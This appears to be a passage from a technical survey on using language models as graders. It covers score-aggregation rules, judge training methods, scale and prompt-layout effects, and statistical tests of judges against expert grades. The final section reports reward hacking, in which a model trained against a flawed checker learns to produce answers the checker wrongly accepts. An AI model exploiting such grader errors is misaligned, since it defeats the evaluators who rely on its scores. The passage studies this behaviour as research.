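Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues introduced this approach for language models as RAIL in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (2024). They tested it on three sizes of Google's PaLM-2, using 1,500 sentence pairs with human similarity scores from 0 to 5 and 1,500 Amazon reviews with star ratings. For each item, they drew 16 samples and compared the mean or median of the samples with the model's ordinary answer, which approximates the mode.

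The gains were consistent but small. On sentence similarity, the mean reduced the root mean squared error from 1.078 to 1.028 for the smallest model and from 0.628 to 0.610 for the largest. On the reviews, the median reduced the mean absolute error from 0.495 to 0.474 for the smallest model and from 0.294 to 0.291 for the largest. Lukasik and colleagues note that the benefit shrinks as models grow, sometimes because larger models spread their probability less. If a judge puts 98% of its probability on one score, all three rules give almost the same number.

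Zhang and colleagues report similar gains in rubric grading, which these tasks don't involve. For three judges that they didn't train further, switching from the written score to the mean raised the average Pearson's r by 0.001 to 0.016 and Spearman's ρ by 0.010 to 0.022. They call this a free lunch, but Kendall's τ fell for all three judges, by 0.008 to 0.031. A likely reason is that a judge writing whole numbers gives many similar responses the same score, while the mean orders almost every pair, including pairs that the judge can't really tell apart.

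The derivations also assume that the judge's probabilities are accurate, but Lukasik and colleagues found that adjusting them helped. In their main results, they raised each probability to the fourth power and rescaled the results to sum to 1, which is equivalent to dividing the temperature by four. In the example above, this would increase the probability of a 5 from 0.40 to 0.75 and the mean from 3.2 to 4.0. The mean score therefore depends on a setting that the evaluator must choose, ideally using responses with trusted grades.

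No decision rule can produce accurate scores from probabilities that contain little information. *TRACT* applied the mean rule to Mistral-7B, a small open model, without any training or written reasoning. Across four sets of graded responses, the resulting scores had an average correlation of only 0.247 with the gold scores.

### Training a judge to predict numbers

Evaluators with access to a model's weights can train it as a judge on graded responses. The usual training loss is *cross-entropy*, −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the judge assigns to the gold score. Like exact-match marking, this loss ignores how far off the wrong scores are. Suppose the gold score is 5 and two judges both assign it a probability of 0.6. One puts the remaining 0.4 on 4 and the other puts it on 1. Both have a cross-entropy of 0.51, although the second judge's wrong score is much further from 5.

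*Regression-aware fine-tuning*, or RAFT, from Lukasik, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning*, replaces this with the squared error of the mean score:

RAFT loss = (Σ k × p(k) − y)²

The sum runs over the possible scores k. The first judge's mean is 4.6 and its loss is 0.16, while the second's mean is 3.4 and its loss is 2.56. Training now optimises the same number that the evaluator will report. However, the loss depends only on the distribution's mean, so a judge that splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5 has a loss of zero when the gold score is 3.

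RAFT in this form leaves out written reasoning, which *TRACT* adds. TRACT's loss is a weighted RAFT loss plus the cross-entropy of the reasoning and the gold score. The training set, Feedback Collection, has about 100,000 responses. Suitable reasoning to train on is hard to find, because GPT-4 wrote the responses and reasoning in this set and assigned the scores, but in use the judge has to rely on its own reasoning. A judge trained on GPT-4's reasoning had a root mean squared error of 0.12 on the training responses when given GPT-4's reasoning and 0.63 when given its own.

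*TRACT* therefore trains in two stages. The first trains a temporary judge on GPT-4's reasoning. This judge then writes new reasoning for every training response, and the software replaces its scores with the original ones. The second stage starts again from the untrained model and trains it on the new reasoning. The resulting judge had an error of 0.45 both when it read the reasoning it was trained on and when it wrote fresh reasoning. Continuing from the temporary judge in the second stage, instead of starting again, lowered the average correlation on the test sets from 0.650 to 0.515.

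*TRACT* still treats every piece of the judge's own reasoning as equally good. REAL, Zhang and colleagues' method, uses reinforcement learning to favour reasoning that leads to accurate scores. The judge grades each training response several times, and each piece of reasoning c earns a reward:

r = −(mean score after c − y)² + λ log p(y after c)

The second term favours judges that give the gold score itself a high probability, and λ sets its weight. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the reward doesn't depend on the model's own parameters, but this one does, because it comes from the judge's probabilities. The gradient (the direction in which training changes the model) therefore has two parts:

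gradient = average of [r × ∇ log p(c) + ∇r]

The first part makes well-rewarded reasoning more likely, and the second improves the score that follows it.

Both papers trained Mistral-7B on Feedback Collection and tested it on the same four sets of responses. The table shows the average Pearson correlation with the gold scores.

| Training | *TRACT* experiments | REAL experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, no reasoning, written score | 0.488 | – |
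| Cross-entropy, GPT-4's reasoning, written score | 0.557 | – |
| RAFT, no reasoning | 0.623 | – |
| RAFT, GPT-4's reasoning | 0.556 | 0.556 |
| TRACT | 0.650 | 0.632 |
| Reinforcement learning, exact-match reward | – | 0.641 |
| REAL | – | 0.679 |

Adding reasoning to RAFT improved the judge only when the reasoning was its own. Adding GPT-4's reasoning made it worse. The squared-error loss also matters. With cross-entropy loss instead and the judge's own reasoning, the correlation was 0.617 using the mean and 0.521 using the written score.

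REAL also reduced the root mean squared error from 1.103 points to 0.968. Most of the gain seems to come from basing the reward on the whole distribution. Suppose the gold score is 5 and the judge writes 5 after two different pieces of reasoning, but its mean scores are 4.99 and 4.70. A reward based on the written score would be the same for both, while REAL gives the first a higher reward. The correlation fell to 0.634 when Zhang and colleagues used squared error on the written score as the reward, but only to 0.673 when they removed the second part of the gradient.

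The gains depend on the test set. On Feedback Bench, which comes from the same source as the training data, REAL did slightly worse than TRACT (0.932 against 0.939). On the other three sets, it scored 0.053 to 0.072 higher. With the larger Qwen3-32B, REAL training raised the average from 0.527 to 0.710. But on one of the sets, FLASK, the untrained model ranked responses slightly better (ρ of 0.604 against 0.586), so a strong general model may not always need this training.

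Most of the gold scores in these tests also came from a model. GPT-4 scored Feedback Bench, and *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) lists no human scores for two of the other sets, Vicuna Bench and the version of MT Bench used here. The table therefore mainly shows how well a small judge learned to predict GPT-4's scores, and it may not predict an expert's scores equally well.

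Another option is to replace score tokens with a *regression head*, a small network that reads the language model's internal representations and outputs a number directly. Su and Lease (2026), in *RELISH*, trained a head with about 3.5 million parameters on top of unmodified models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The head refines a running summary of the text three times before predicting the score. On six datasets of sentence similarity, translation quality and code quality, its average correlation was 0.729, compared with 0.661 for RAFT.

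The design of the head matters. A simple linear head reached 0.444, lower than the 0.550 from asking the model for a number. RAFT did better than RELISH when there were fewer than 256 training examples. RELISH also gives no written reasons for its scores, and Su and Lease didn't test it on rubric grading.

### When the probabilities are unavailable

Some commercial models return text without token probabilities. The evaluator can then ask for the score several times at a temperature above zero and estimate the model's distribution over scores from the samples. As with token probabilities, the average is used for squared error, the median for absolute error and the most frequent score for exact match.

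Sampling adds error of its own. If the judge's distribution has variance σ² and matches the real uncertainty, the expected squared error of an average of n samples is σ²(1 + 1/n). With the distribution in the example, σ² is 2.96:

| Samples averaged | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.92 |
| 4 | 3.70 |
| 16 | 3.15 |
| Exact mean | 2.96 |

Using a single random score is almost as bad as reporting the mode. Four samples remove most of the avoidable error, and the next twelve remove much less. If the judge writes out its reasoning, 16 samples require about 16 times as much output as one.

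Sampling several pieces of reasoning can still be useful when the score probabilities are available. Once a judge has written that an essay is off topic, it will probably put nearly all its probability on a low score, even if another attempt would reach the opposite conclusion. The probabilities show only the uncertainty left after that reasoning, while averaging over several pieces also captures the disagreement between them. In the *TRACT* experiments, averaging helped judges with conventional training but made little difference to the TRACT judge. REAL also gained almost nothing, going from 0.679 with one sample to 0.681 with ten.

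When the possible scores form a short list, reading all their probabilities is exact. With finer scales, a list can miss values that the model would write. Lukasik and colleagues compared sampling with a list of 11 evenly spaced scores on sentence similarity, using three sizes of another Google model, FLAN-T5. Sampling had a lower error for all three sizes. For the largest model, the list had a higher error (0.741) than the model's ordinary answer (0.713).

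Asking the judge for decimals takes less compute but may not help. Rao and Callison-Burch cite earlier work in which judges mostly returned whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals.

### The numerical scale

A score of 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 should mean the same as 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13 scales. The study had GPT-5-mini answer questions from six benchmarks and grade its own answers on every scale, then converted all the scores to a range of 0 to 100.

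Switching between familiar scales changed average scores less than individual scores. Replacing a 0-to-5 scale with a 0-to-10 or 0-to-100 scale changed a benchmark's average by at most 4.1 points. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the 0-to-100 scale changed the average by 0.7 points, but the scores of 24% of answers changed by more than 10 points.

Odd scales distorted the scores more. With a scale from 0.3 to 0.7, the average on a set of difficult chatbot prompts fell from 97.4 to 88.3. With a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, 81.5% of scores differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0-to-100 scale. The judge gave 58.5% of answers a 7.0, which it probably used as a top or near-top score, but 7.0 converts to only 80 out of 100. A scale from 1.3 to 2.04 looks just as odd but distorted the scores far less, because the judge often gave 2.0, which is close to the maximum.

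Telling the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer reduced how often the 6.2-to-7.2 scale moved a score by more than 10 points. The share of scores moved that much fell from 64.8% to 3.2% on mathematics questions, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% on the chatbot prompts, where it is less obvious which answers deserve the maximum. Listing every permitted score was less effective on both.

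Kim and colleagues also compared the 0-to-5 scale with one from 0.74 to 1.48 for 17 judges. The share of scores that moved by more than 10 points ranged from 5.3% for Qwen3.7-Plus to 99.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. For Llama-3.1-70B it was 94%, yet that judge separated correct from incorrect answers quite well (0.888 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Its scores were therefore still useful for ranking, though their level depended heavily on the scale.

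The main comparisons include no second grading on the same scale, so some of the change in scores may be ordinary variation between gradings. The judges also scored without a detailed rubric. Describing each level might make the choice of scale matter less, but Kim and colleagues leave that question open. Meanwhile, it makes sense to choose a familiar scale with a round maximum, state what earns the maximum, and use the same scale for every response in a comparison.

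### The layout of the scoring prompt

Even with a fixed 1-to-5 scale, a judge's scores depend on how the prompt presents it. Li and colleagues had five judges grade responses from four benchmarks at temperature zero. The standard prompt described the levels from 1 to 5 and had no reference answer. The researchers then reversed or shuffled the levels, or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals.

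On BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 responses with human scores, reversing the order of the score levels changed 24% of GPT-4o's scores and 46% of those from the much smaller Qwen3-8B, mostly by a single level. Overall accuracy changed little. GPT-4o's rank correlation with the human scores rose from 0.567 to 0.584, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 0.509 to 0.522. Layout therefore matters most when someone relies on individual scores or compares results from two different prompts.

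Li and colleagues recommend unconventional layouts, such as reversed levels or letter grades, but their results are too mixed to support a general rule. For example, Roman numerals slightly improved GPT-4o's rank correlation on all four benchmarks but lowered Qwen3-8B's on all four.

Shuffling the levels also had mixed effects. It lowered Qwen3-8B's rank correlation on every benchmark but gave GPT-4o its best result of any layout on BiGGen Bench. Rao and Callison-Burch's grading software, Autorubric, shuffles the options by default to prevent a judge from favouring a particular position. When they turned shuffling off, the share of exactly correct labels fell by 0.4 percentage points for Gemini-3-Flash and 4.3 for GPT-5.4-nano, but rose by 4.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. They ran each setup only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. An evaluator can try two or three layouts on responses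 with trusted grades and keep the one that best matches those grades.

The score attached to a reference answer had a clearer effect. When the prompt included a reference answer marked 5, GPT-4o changed 46% of its scores on BiGGen Bench, and agreement with the human scores improved. Its rank correlation was 0.605 in a separate run that combined such a reference with a majority vote over three gradings. With references marked 1 to 4, three of the judges tended to give other responses a similar score. A prompt with only one reference answer should therefore use one that deserves full marks.

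### One overall number or a sum of verdicts

With an analytic rubric, the evaluator needs a second rule to combine the verdicts. Autorubric uses HealthBench's formula but limits each score to between 0 and 1. A criterion with several levels contributes a fraction of its weight, such as 0.5 for "somewhat clear". If a rubric lists only faults, the score starts at 1 and falls with each fault found.

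The software also has to combine several judges' answers to the same criterion. By default, it takes the majority for yes-or-no criteria, the mean for ordered levels and the most common answer for unordered categories. For yes-or-no criteria, the evaluator can also require a unanimous yes or accept a single one. Suppose three judges each detect an invented test result 80% of the time and falsely report one 10% of the time, and that their errors are independent:

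| Rule for reporting the fault | Real faults found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| All three judges | 51% | 0.1% |
| Majority | 90% | 2.8% |
| Any judge | 99% | 27% |

The "any" rule suits a safety check if a human will review the alarms. But judges often make the same mistakes, so the real differences between the rules would probably be smaller.

A judge may also answer that it cannot assess a criterion. Suppose it can't assess the 6-point criterion for the reply about insulin, but finds that the reply meets the other three positive criteria, worth 5, 7 and 4 points. Autorubric skips criteria that the judge can't assess by default, which gives 16/16, or 1.00. Half credit for the 6-point criterion gives 19/22, or 0.86, and no credit gives 16/22, or 0.73.

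Adding up yes-or-no verdicts discards the judge's uncertainty, just as reporting the mode does. Suppose a checklist has ten equally weighted criteria and the judge gives each a 60% probability of being met. Counting each one as a yes produces a perfect score, but the expected number of criteria met is six. If the probabilities are available, the evaluator can use them in the formula in place of the verdicts. As long as the score stays between 0 and 1, this gives the expected total, which is the prediction that minimizes expected squared error. This holds even if the criteria are related, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means.

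A sum has an advantage over a single overall number because random errors partly cancel. If a judge gets 20% of its verdicts wrong on a 20-item checklist, and the errors are independent and go in both directions, the total will typically be off by about 0.10 on a 0-to-1 scale. But if every wrong verdict is a yes that should have been a no, the total will be 0.20 too high on average, however long the checklist is.

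Rao and Callison-Burch's results show that a judge's leniency can remain after this averaging. They had two judges grade three AI research agents on 65 questions with 931 yes-or-no criteria. Both judges ranked the agents in the same order, but OpenAI's agent scored 0.620 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 0.771 with Gemini-3-Flash. Using many criteria therefore doesn't make different judges' scores interchangeable, and fitting the scores to human grades is a separate step.

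Separate verdicts show where a judge goes wrong. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test with 100 chatbot conversations, Gemini-3-Flash identified 70% of the replies that were too short but only 14% of those that were too long. An overall score would have hidden this weakness. An evaluator who knows about it can rewrite the criterion or check length with a word count.

Their study didn't compare these sums with a single overall score from the same judge. Huynh and colleagues' results mostly favoured the overall score, which also takes less compute, so it may be the better choice when only the final number matters.

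## Testing a model judge against expert grades

An evaluator can test a model judge by running it on responses that experts have graded and comparing its grades with theirs. The result depends on which responses the experts grade, how the evaluator counts errors, and how good a judge must be to replace a human grader.

### Choosing responses for the experts to grade

The sample should include every kind of response that the judge will later grade, from all the systems and across the whole range of quality. A random sample does this on average, but it may contain very few bad responses. If 5% of responses contain an invented test result, a sample of 100 will have about five of them, too few to show how often the judge catches this fault. The evaluator can ask the experts to grade extra responses that probably have the fault, and report those results separately. Mixing them into the main sample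 would widen the range of quality and so raise the correlation between the judge's grades and the experts', even though the judge had not improved.

A small random sample can also be unrepresentative by bad luck. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, use cheap grades from other models to make this less likely:

1. The judge and several other models score every response.
2. The software calculates the judge's average agreement with the other models over the whole set.
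3. It draws 20 random subsets of the size that the experts can afford to grade, and keeps the one whose average agreement is closest to that of the whole set.
4. The experts grade that subset, and the evaluator calculates the judge's agreement with them.

Across 15 datasets and four agreement statistics, the estimates had 18.7% less error than those from random samples, and the method needed 32.5% fewer expert grades. This saved up to $1,042 on one medical dataset. The advantage was smaller when the goal was only to decide whether agreement exceeded a threshold.

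The method works only if a subset with typical agreement between models also has typical agreement with experts. The subset isn't a simple random sample, so ordinary significance tests don't strictly apply to it. It may also contain too few rare faults, because the software matches only one statistic.

### Comparing the grades

The experts shouldn't see the judge's scores, for the same reason that exam boards hide the first examiner's mark from the second. It is also best if neither the experts nor the judge know which system wrote each response. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a review of 134 studies, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) recommend hiding this from judges because some prefer answers from related models. They found that judges often agreed moderately or strongly with experts in the studies that compared them, but that reliability varied a lot between tasks.

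With an analytic rubric, the evaluator should compare the verdicts on each criterion as well as the totals, because wrong verdicts can cancel out. Suppose a judge grading a reply about insulin withholds the 6 points it earned for addressing the fear of needles. The judge also awards 4 undeserved points for referring dosing to a clinician and fails to deduct 2 points for technical language. The total is still correct because the three errors add up to zero.

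A *false accept* gives a response credit it doesn't deserve, and a *false reject* withholds credit it does deserve. For a negative criterion, a false accept means overlooking the fault. The evaluator should report the two rates separately, because overall accuracy can hide missed faults, as it did for the language models that checked grammar benchmarks.

### The alternative annotator test

Since a fixed threshold ignores how much the experts disagree, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the judge with the people it would replace. They recommend at least three graders and 50 to 100 responses. The test has six steps:

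1. Set one grader aside.
2. For each response that this person graded, measure how far the person's score is from the other graders' scores, and how far the judge's score is from them. For numerical scores, the distance is the root mean squared difference. For categories, use the share of exact matches.
3. Calculate ρᶠ, the share of responses on which the judge is at least as close to the others as the person is, and ρʰ, the share on which the person is at least as close as the judge. Ties count towards both.
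4. Test whether ρᶠ is significantly greater than ρʰ − ε. The allowance ε reflects the fact that a model judge costs less.
5. Repeat this for every grader, and correct the results for multiple testing.
6. Calculate the *winning rate* ω, the share of graders for whom the result is significant. The judge passes if ω is at least 0.5.

Suppose three physicians give a reply 8, 4 and 6 out of 10, and the judge gives it 5:

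| Physician set aside | Physician's distance from the other two | Judge's distance from the other two | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (8) | 3.16 | 1.00 | Judge |
| Second (4) | 3.16 | 2.24 | Judge |
| Third (6) | 2.00 | 2.24 | Physician |

The judge does well here because its scores are near the middle of the graders' scores. Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge that always predicted the graders' mean would be at least as close as any grader on every response.

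They set ε to 0.1 for crowd-workers, 0.15 for skilled graders and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs most. With enough responses, a judge could pass against experts even if it were closer than the human only 45% of the time. A judge that passes is therefore good enough for its price, but it may be slightly worse than a human.

At least one of six models passed with at least one prompt on nine of ten datasets, but none passed on MT-Bench. Results also varied within a task. Every judge that graded images of skin lesions passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. On ratings of news summaries, no model passed until the prompt included graded examples.

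Calderon and colleagues suggest comparing judges by their average ρᶠ, which they call the *average advantage probability*. It usually ranks judges in much the same order as accuracy or correlation does, but on the news summaries it ranked Mistral-7B first, at 0.62, even though that model's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with human scores. GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.54 but an average advantage probability of 0.48. The researchers partly attribute this to the uneven distribution of scores. If most summaries get the same grade, a judge that nearly always gives that grade will be close to the human graders without distinguishing good summaries from bad ones, so evaluators should also check the correlation.

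### When different people grade different responses

The test follows individual graders, so each must grade many responses, but large projects often split the work among dozens of people who grade a few each. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to such data. The software draws a random sample of the responses, with replacement, and picks three human grades for each. It calculates Krippendorff's α for these grades, replaces one grade per response with the judge's, and calculates α again. It repeats this hundreds of times.

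The judge passes if it increases disagreement, 1 − α, by no more than 10% in at least 95% of the repetitions. If the human α is 0.60, for example, α can fall no lower than 0.56. The method needs three grades per response, so it can't be used on most of HealthBench's cases.

In simulations with known correct answers, judges that were more accurate than the humans passed 88% of the time with 100 responses and 98% with 200. Less accurate judges passed less than 5% of the time. On an image dataset with known labels, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

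Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Judges passed in 71 of 201 cases with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best of up to five prompts for each judge. Some of the extra passes may be luck, because choosing the best prompt after seeing the results gives a judge several chances to pass. An evaluator who tries several prompts should choose one using one set of responses and run the test on a different set.

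The results depended mainly on the task. Every judge passed the test on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where the human α was 0.90 and the best judge reduced it to 0.61. A pass means little when people barely agree, because the allowance grows with their disagreement. Even a judge that answered at random began to pass once the human α fell below 0.1, so the researchers recommend a human α of at least 0.2. A judge can also pass by agreeing with the larger of two groups of graders who have different standards.

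### The two-stage rule of *Judge's Verdict*

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, use a simpler rule. Three people scored 1,994 answers against reference answers, giving 0, 0.5 or 1, and 54 models did the same task. In the first stage, a judge's scores must have a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. The second stage catches judges that rank answers well but are too severe or lenient. It compares the judge's average κ with the three people to their κ with each other:

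z = (judge's κ − mean κ between humans) ÷ standard deviation of κ between humans

A judge with a z between −1 and 1 counts as "human-like", and one above 1 as "super-consistent". Of the 54 judges, 36 passed the first stage. Of those, 23 were human-like and four were super-consistent, so 27 passed overall.

Han and colleagues say that super-consistency, where a judge agrees with people more than they agree with each other, could mean either better reliability or oversimplified judgments. It needn't be a warning sign, because a judge that is more accurate than a single person should show this pattern, as the earlier calculation with true scores showed.

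Both stages have weaknesses. Three people form only three pairs, so the standard deviation is calculated from three values of κ. Based on the published scores, it is about 0.02 to 0.03, so a tiny difference in κ can decide whether a judge passes. Requiring a z within 0.5 of zero for the human-like group would have reduced the number of passing judges from 27 to 18. The correlation threshold of 0.80 suits this task, on which people agreed well (α of 0.79), but a good judge of essays might never reach it.

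### A test on German law exams

BenGER, the benchmark of German legal reasoning, shows how much the choice of rule matters. Nagl and colleagues took three solutions to each of 15 exam cases: one written by a person unaided, one by a person with AI help, and one by a language model. Three reviewers from a pool of five graded each solution without knowing who or what had written it. The author of the case also graded each solution, but not blind. Six model judges used the same ten-criterion rubric and a reference solution.

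The reviewers' highest and lowest grades for a solution differed by 23.9 points out of 100 on average. GPT-5.4-mini, the main judge, had a correlation of 0.76 with the reviewers' mean grade on the 30 solutions with a human author. It would have failed the first stage of *Judge's Verdict*, but it passed the alternative annotator test. The table shows the results for all six judges, with ε set to 0.15. Each cell gives the figure for human-written solutions (with or without AI help), then for model-written ones.

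| Judge | Winning rate ω | Average advantage | Mean error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.60 / 0.00 | 0.62 / 0.41 | 0.0 / −0.5 |
| Opus-4.7 | 0.60 / 0.20 | 0.54 / 0.64 | −2.1 / +1.4 |
| Sonnet-4.6 | 0.40 / 0.00 | 0.57 / 0.45 | +0.6 / +6.9 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.40 / 0.00 | 0.58 / 0.27 | +6.8 / +18.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.20 / 0.00 | 0.56 / 0.45 | +2.1 / +5.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.41 / 0.28 | +8.7 / +16.7 |

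Two judges passed the test on human-written solutions, and none passed on model-written ones. When the case author's grade was the only reference, GPT-5.4-mini also passed on human-written solutions (ω = 0.60) and failed on model-written ones (ω = 0.00). Nagl and colleagues call this version, which used an ε of 0.20, stricter. But a larger ε makes the test easier to pass, so GPT-5.4-mini failed on model-written solutions despite the more lenient setting.

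The passes are fragile. Each reviewer graded only 13 to 21 of the human-written solutions that a judge also scored. Opus-4.7 passed because its third-smallest p-value was 0.0128, just under the limit of 0.0131 set by the correction for multiple testing. If that p-value had been slightly above the limit, none of Opus's results would have counted as significant, and its winning rate would have been 0 instead of 0.60. GPT-5.4-mini passed more clearly, but the 95% confidence interval for its winning rate ran from 0.15 to 0.95.

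The failures on model-written solutions are also less clear than they look. Each reviewer graded only 7 to 11 of these solutions. Opus-4.7 was closer than one reviewer on seven of nine, which still wasn't statistically significant. Its average advantage was higher on model-written solutions than on human-written ones, although its winning rate fell. The other five judges did have a lower average advantage on model-written solutions, so most of them probably do perform worse there, but the winning rate exaggerates the decline.

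### Why a validation may not carry over

A judge can rely on signs of quality that work for one kind of response but not for another. Students who write fluent, well-organised exam answers often know the law well, but a language model can write fluently about the wrong statute. A judge that gives too much credit for fluency could therefore be fairly accurate on students' solutions and still score models' responses far too high.

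Gemini-3.1-Pro's scores fit this explanation. They were 6.8 points too high on human-written solutions and 18.2 too high on model-written ones, which would give models about an 11-point advantage in a comparison with people. GPT-5.4-mini had almost no bias on either kind, but its mean absolute error rose from 10.8 points on human-written solutions to 13.1 on model-written ones, and its correlation with the reviewers on whether the result was legally correct fell from 0.76 to 0.62. Noisier human grades probably don't explain either change, because the reviewers agreed about as well on model-written solutions as on unaided human ones (an ICC for a single reviewer of 0.69 against 0.71).

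The evaluator therefore needs to check the judge separately on enough responses of each kind it will grade. Newer models may also make mistakes that weren't in the original sample, and then the evaluator needs new expert grades.

### How accurate judges are on single criteria

HealthBench (2025) compared its grader's verdicts with physicians' verdicts on individual criteria and reported a macro-F1 of 0.709. Later tests have produced much higher and much lower figures, largely because they use different cases.

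In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 3,486 judgments on whether a response followed one part of an instruction. Four models first judged whole checklists, and the researchers discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The models then judged the remaining criteria one at a time. Those they now agreed on became the "easy" set. Two more models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, reviewed the arguments for the criteria still in dispute, and the cases on which both agreed became the "hard" set.

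The table shows *balanced accuracy*, the average of the shares of met and unmet criteria that a judge gets right, so guessing scores 50%.

| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 55.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 83.0% |
| o3 | – | 84.8% |

Even the easy set leaves out the easiest criteria, so a judge's accuracy on ordinary checklists should be higher. The top score is also suspect because o3 helped set the labels for the hard set. Two people checked 160 labels from both sets and agreed with 85% of them. If they were right, a perfect judge would score only about 85%.

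*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) used human labels throughout. It had five judges score 5,003 response-criterion pairs from seven benchmarks. Three of the judges were inexpensive language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). The other two, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, were *decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text.

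| Material | Type of criterion | Language models | Jev | Decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers (RiceChem) | Yes or no | 76–79% | 81% | 80% |
| Medical replies (HealthBench) | Yes or no | 70–80% | 77% | 75% |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | Levels | 39–55% | 49% | 63% |
| Learners' essays (ELLIPSE) | Levels | 14–30% | 13% | 47% |

Each figure is the share of verdicts that were exactly correct. The HealthBench figures are close to the 77.5% of cases on which physicians agreed in Borgohain and Mariathas's analysis. The comparison is rough because the cases differ and the labels here are majority votes.

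Accuracy on learners' essays was very low partly because Jev and the three language models placed the essays lower than the human raters did, and exact matching gives no credit for near misses. The human raters matched the average of their colleagues only 51% of the time. On HelpSteer2, a rule that ignored the reply and always gave the same rating was right 60% of the time, more often than Jev or any of the three language models. Reports of accuracy should therefore include the score of such a rule.

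The decision models were much cheaper. Jev cost about six cents for the whole test, and the language models cost 29 to 325 times as much. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that decision models can often replace inexpensive language models as judges, but that the two kinds make so many of the same mistakes that combining them mostly saves money and adds little accuracy.

The accuracy a judge needs on each criterion also depends on how its verdicts are combined into a score. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on 284 tasks, 124 of which are questions about how a program works. These questions have 10.5 yes-or-no criteria on average, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. Three experts reviewed every task, and the researchers removed any criterion that at least two of the experts found invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive.

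If an answer must meet all ten criteria to pass, a judge that wrongly rejects 5% of met criteria, independently of each other, would fail 40% of perfect answers (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A compensatory formula would lower such answers' average score by only 5%. False accepts matter most for near misses, where a single wrong verdict turns a failure into a pass. In *SWE Atlas*, coding agents passed automatic tests of their refactored code roughly 15 to 40 percentage points more often than they met the mandatory rubric criteria. Agents probably do leave work unfinished, as the researchers argue, but false rejects would also widen the gap.

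### Perturbation tests

An evaluator can find some of a model judge's faults without new expert grades by changing a response and checking whether the score responds as it should. Turning the bullet points in a reply about insulin into paragraphs shouldn't affect its score for medical accuracy. Deleting the warning symptoms of low blood sugar should lower its score for safety. An evaluator needs both kinds of change, because a judge that gives every response a 3 passes any test in which the score should stay the same.

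*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of the same name, from the research organisation RAND, that automates such tests for any combination of model and rubric. The paper reports eight tests on two safety benchmarks, FORTRESS and HarmBench, and on a collection of student essays called Persuade. No judge stayed reliable under every kind of change. Judges were more stable on the safety benchmarks, where they mostly gave yes-or-no verdicts, than on the essays, which they scored from 1 to 6. This doesn't prove that essays are harder to judge, because a six-level scale leaves more room for scores to change.

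Except on FORTRESS, format changes hurt grading the most, even more than changes to meaning. This could distort a comparison between two chatbots if one uses more headings and lists. To check for this, the evaluator can put a sample of responses into the same format and have the judge grade them again.

### Using the scores to select or train responses

Errors do more harm when someone uses the scores to choose between responses. Suppose ten responses all deserve 50 out of 100, and the judge is unbiased but makes random errors with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the ten scores will be about 65 on average, 15 points too high, because the top-scoring response is usually one that the judge overrated.

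A judge's leniency affects which response is chosen only when the judge is more lenient towards some kinds of response than others. For example, using Gemini-3.1-Pro's scores to choose between students' and models' solutions would favour the models.

When good responses are rare, false accepts matter far more than false rejects. Suppose a program generates answers until the judge accepts one, and only 10% of the answers are correct:

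| False rejects | False accepts | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 51% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 5% | 20% | 35% |

Doubling the false rejects mostly adds time, but doubling the false accepts means that most of the accepted answers are wrong. Generating more answers doesn't help, because each accepted answer is just as likely to be wrong. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites earlier work that found this limit for computer programs that had to pass a flawed set of tests.

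Training a model against a judge can make the judge's errors more frequent, because the model learns to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) measured this with a checker that accepted numerical answers if they were close enough to the correct one. One version accepted wrong answers on both sides of the correct one, and the other accepted them on only one side, so its range was half as wide. The one-sided checker wrongly accepted fewer answers at the start, but training with it gave worse results, especially for the open model OLMo. This is probably because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate. With both checkers, the share of wrong answers that the checker accepted rose to nearly 100%, so an error rate measured before training can be much too low for the trained model.

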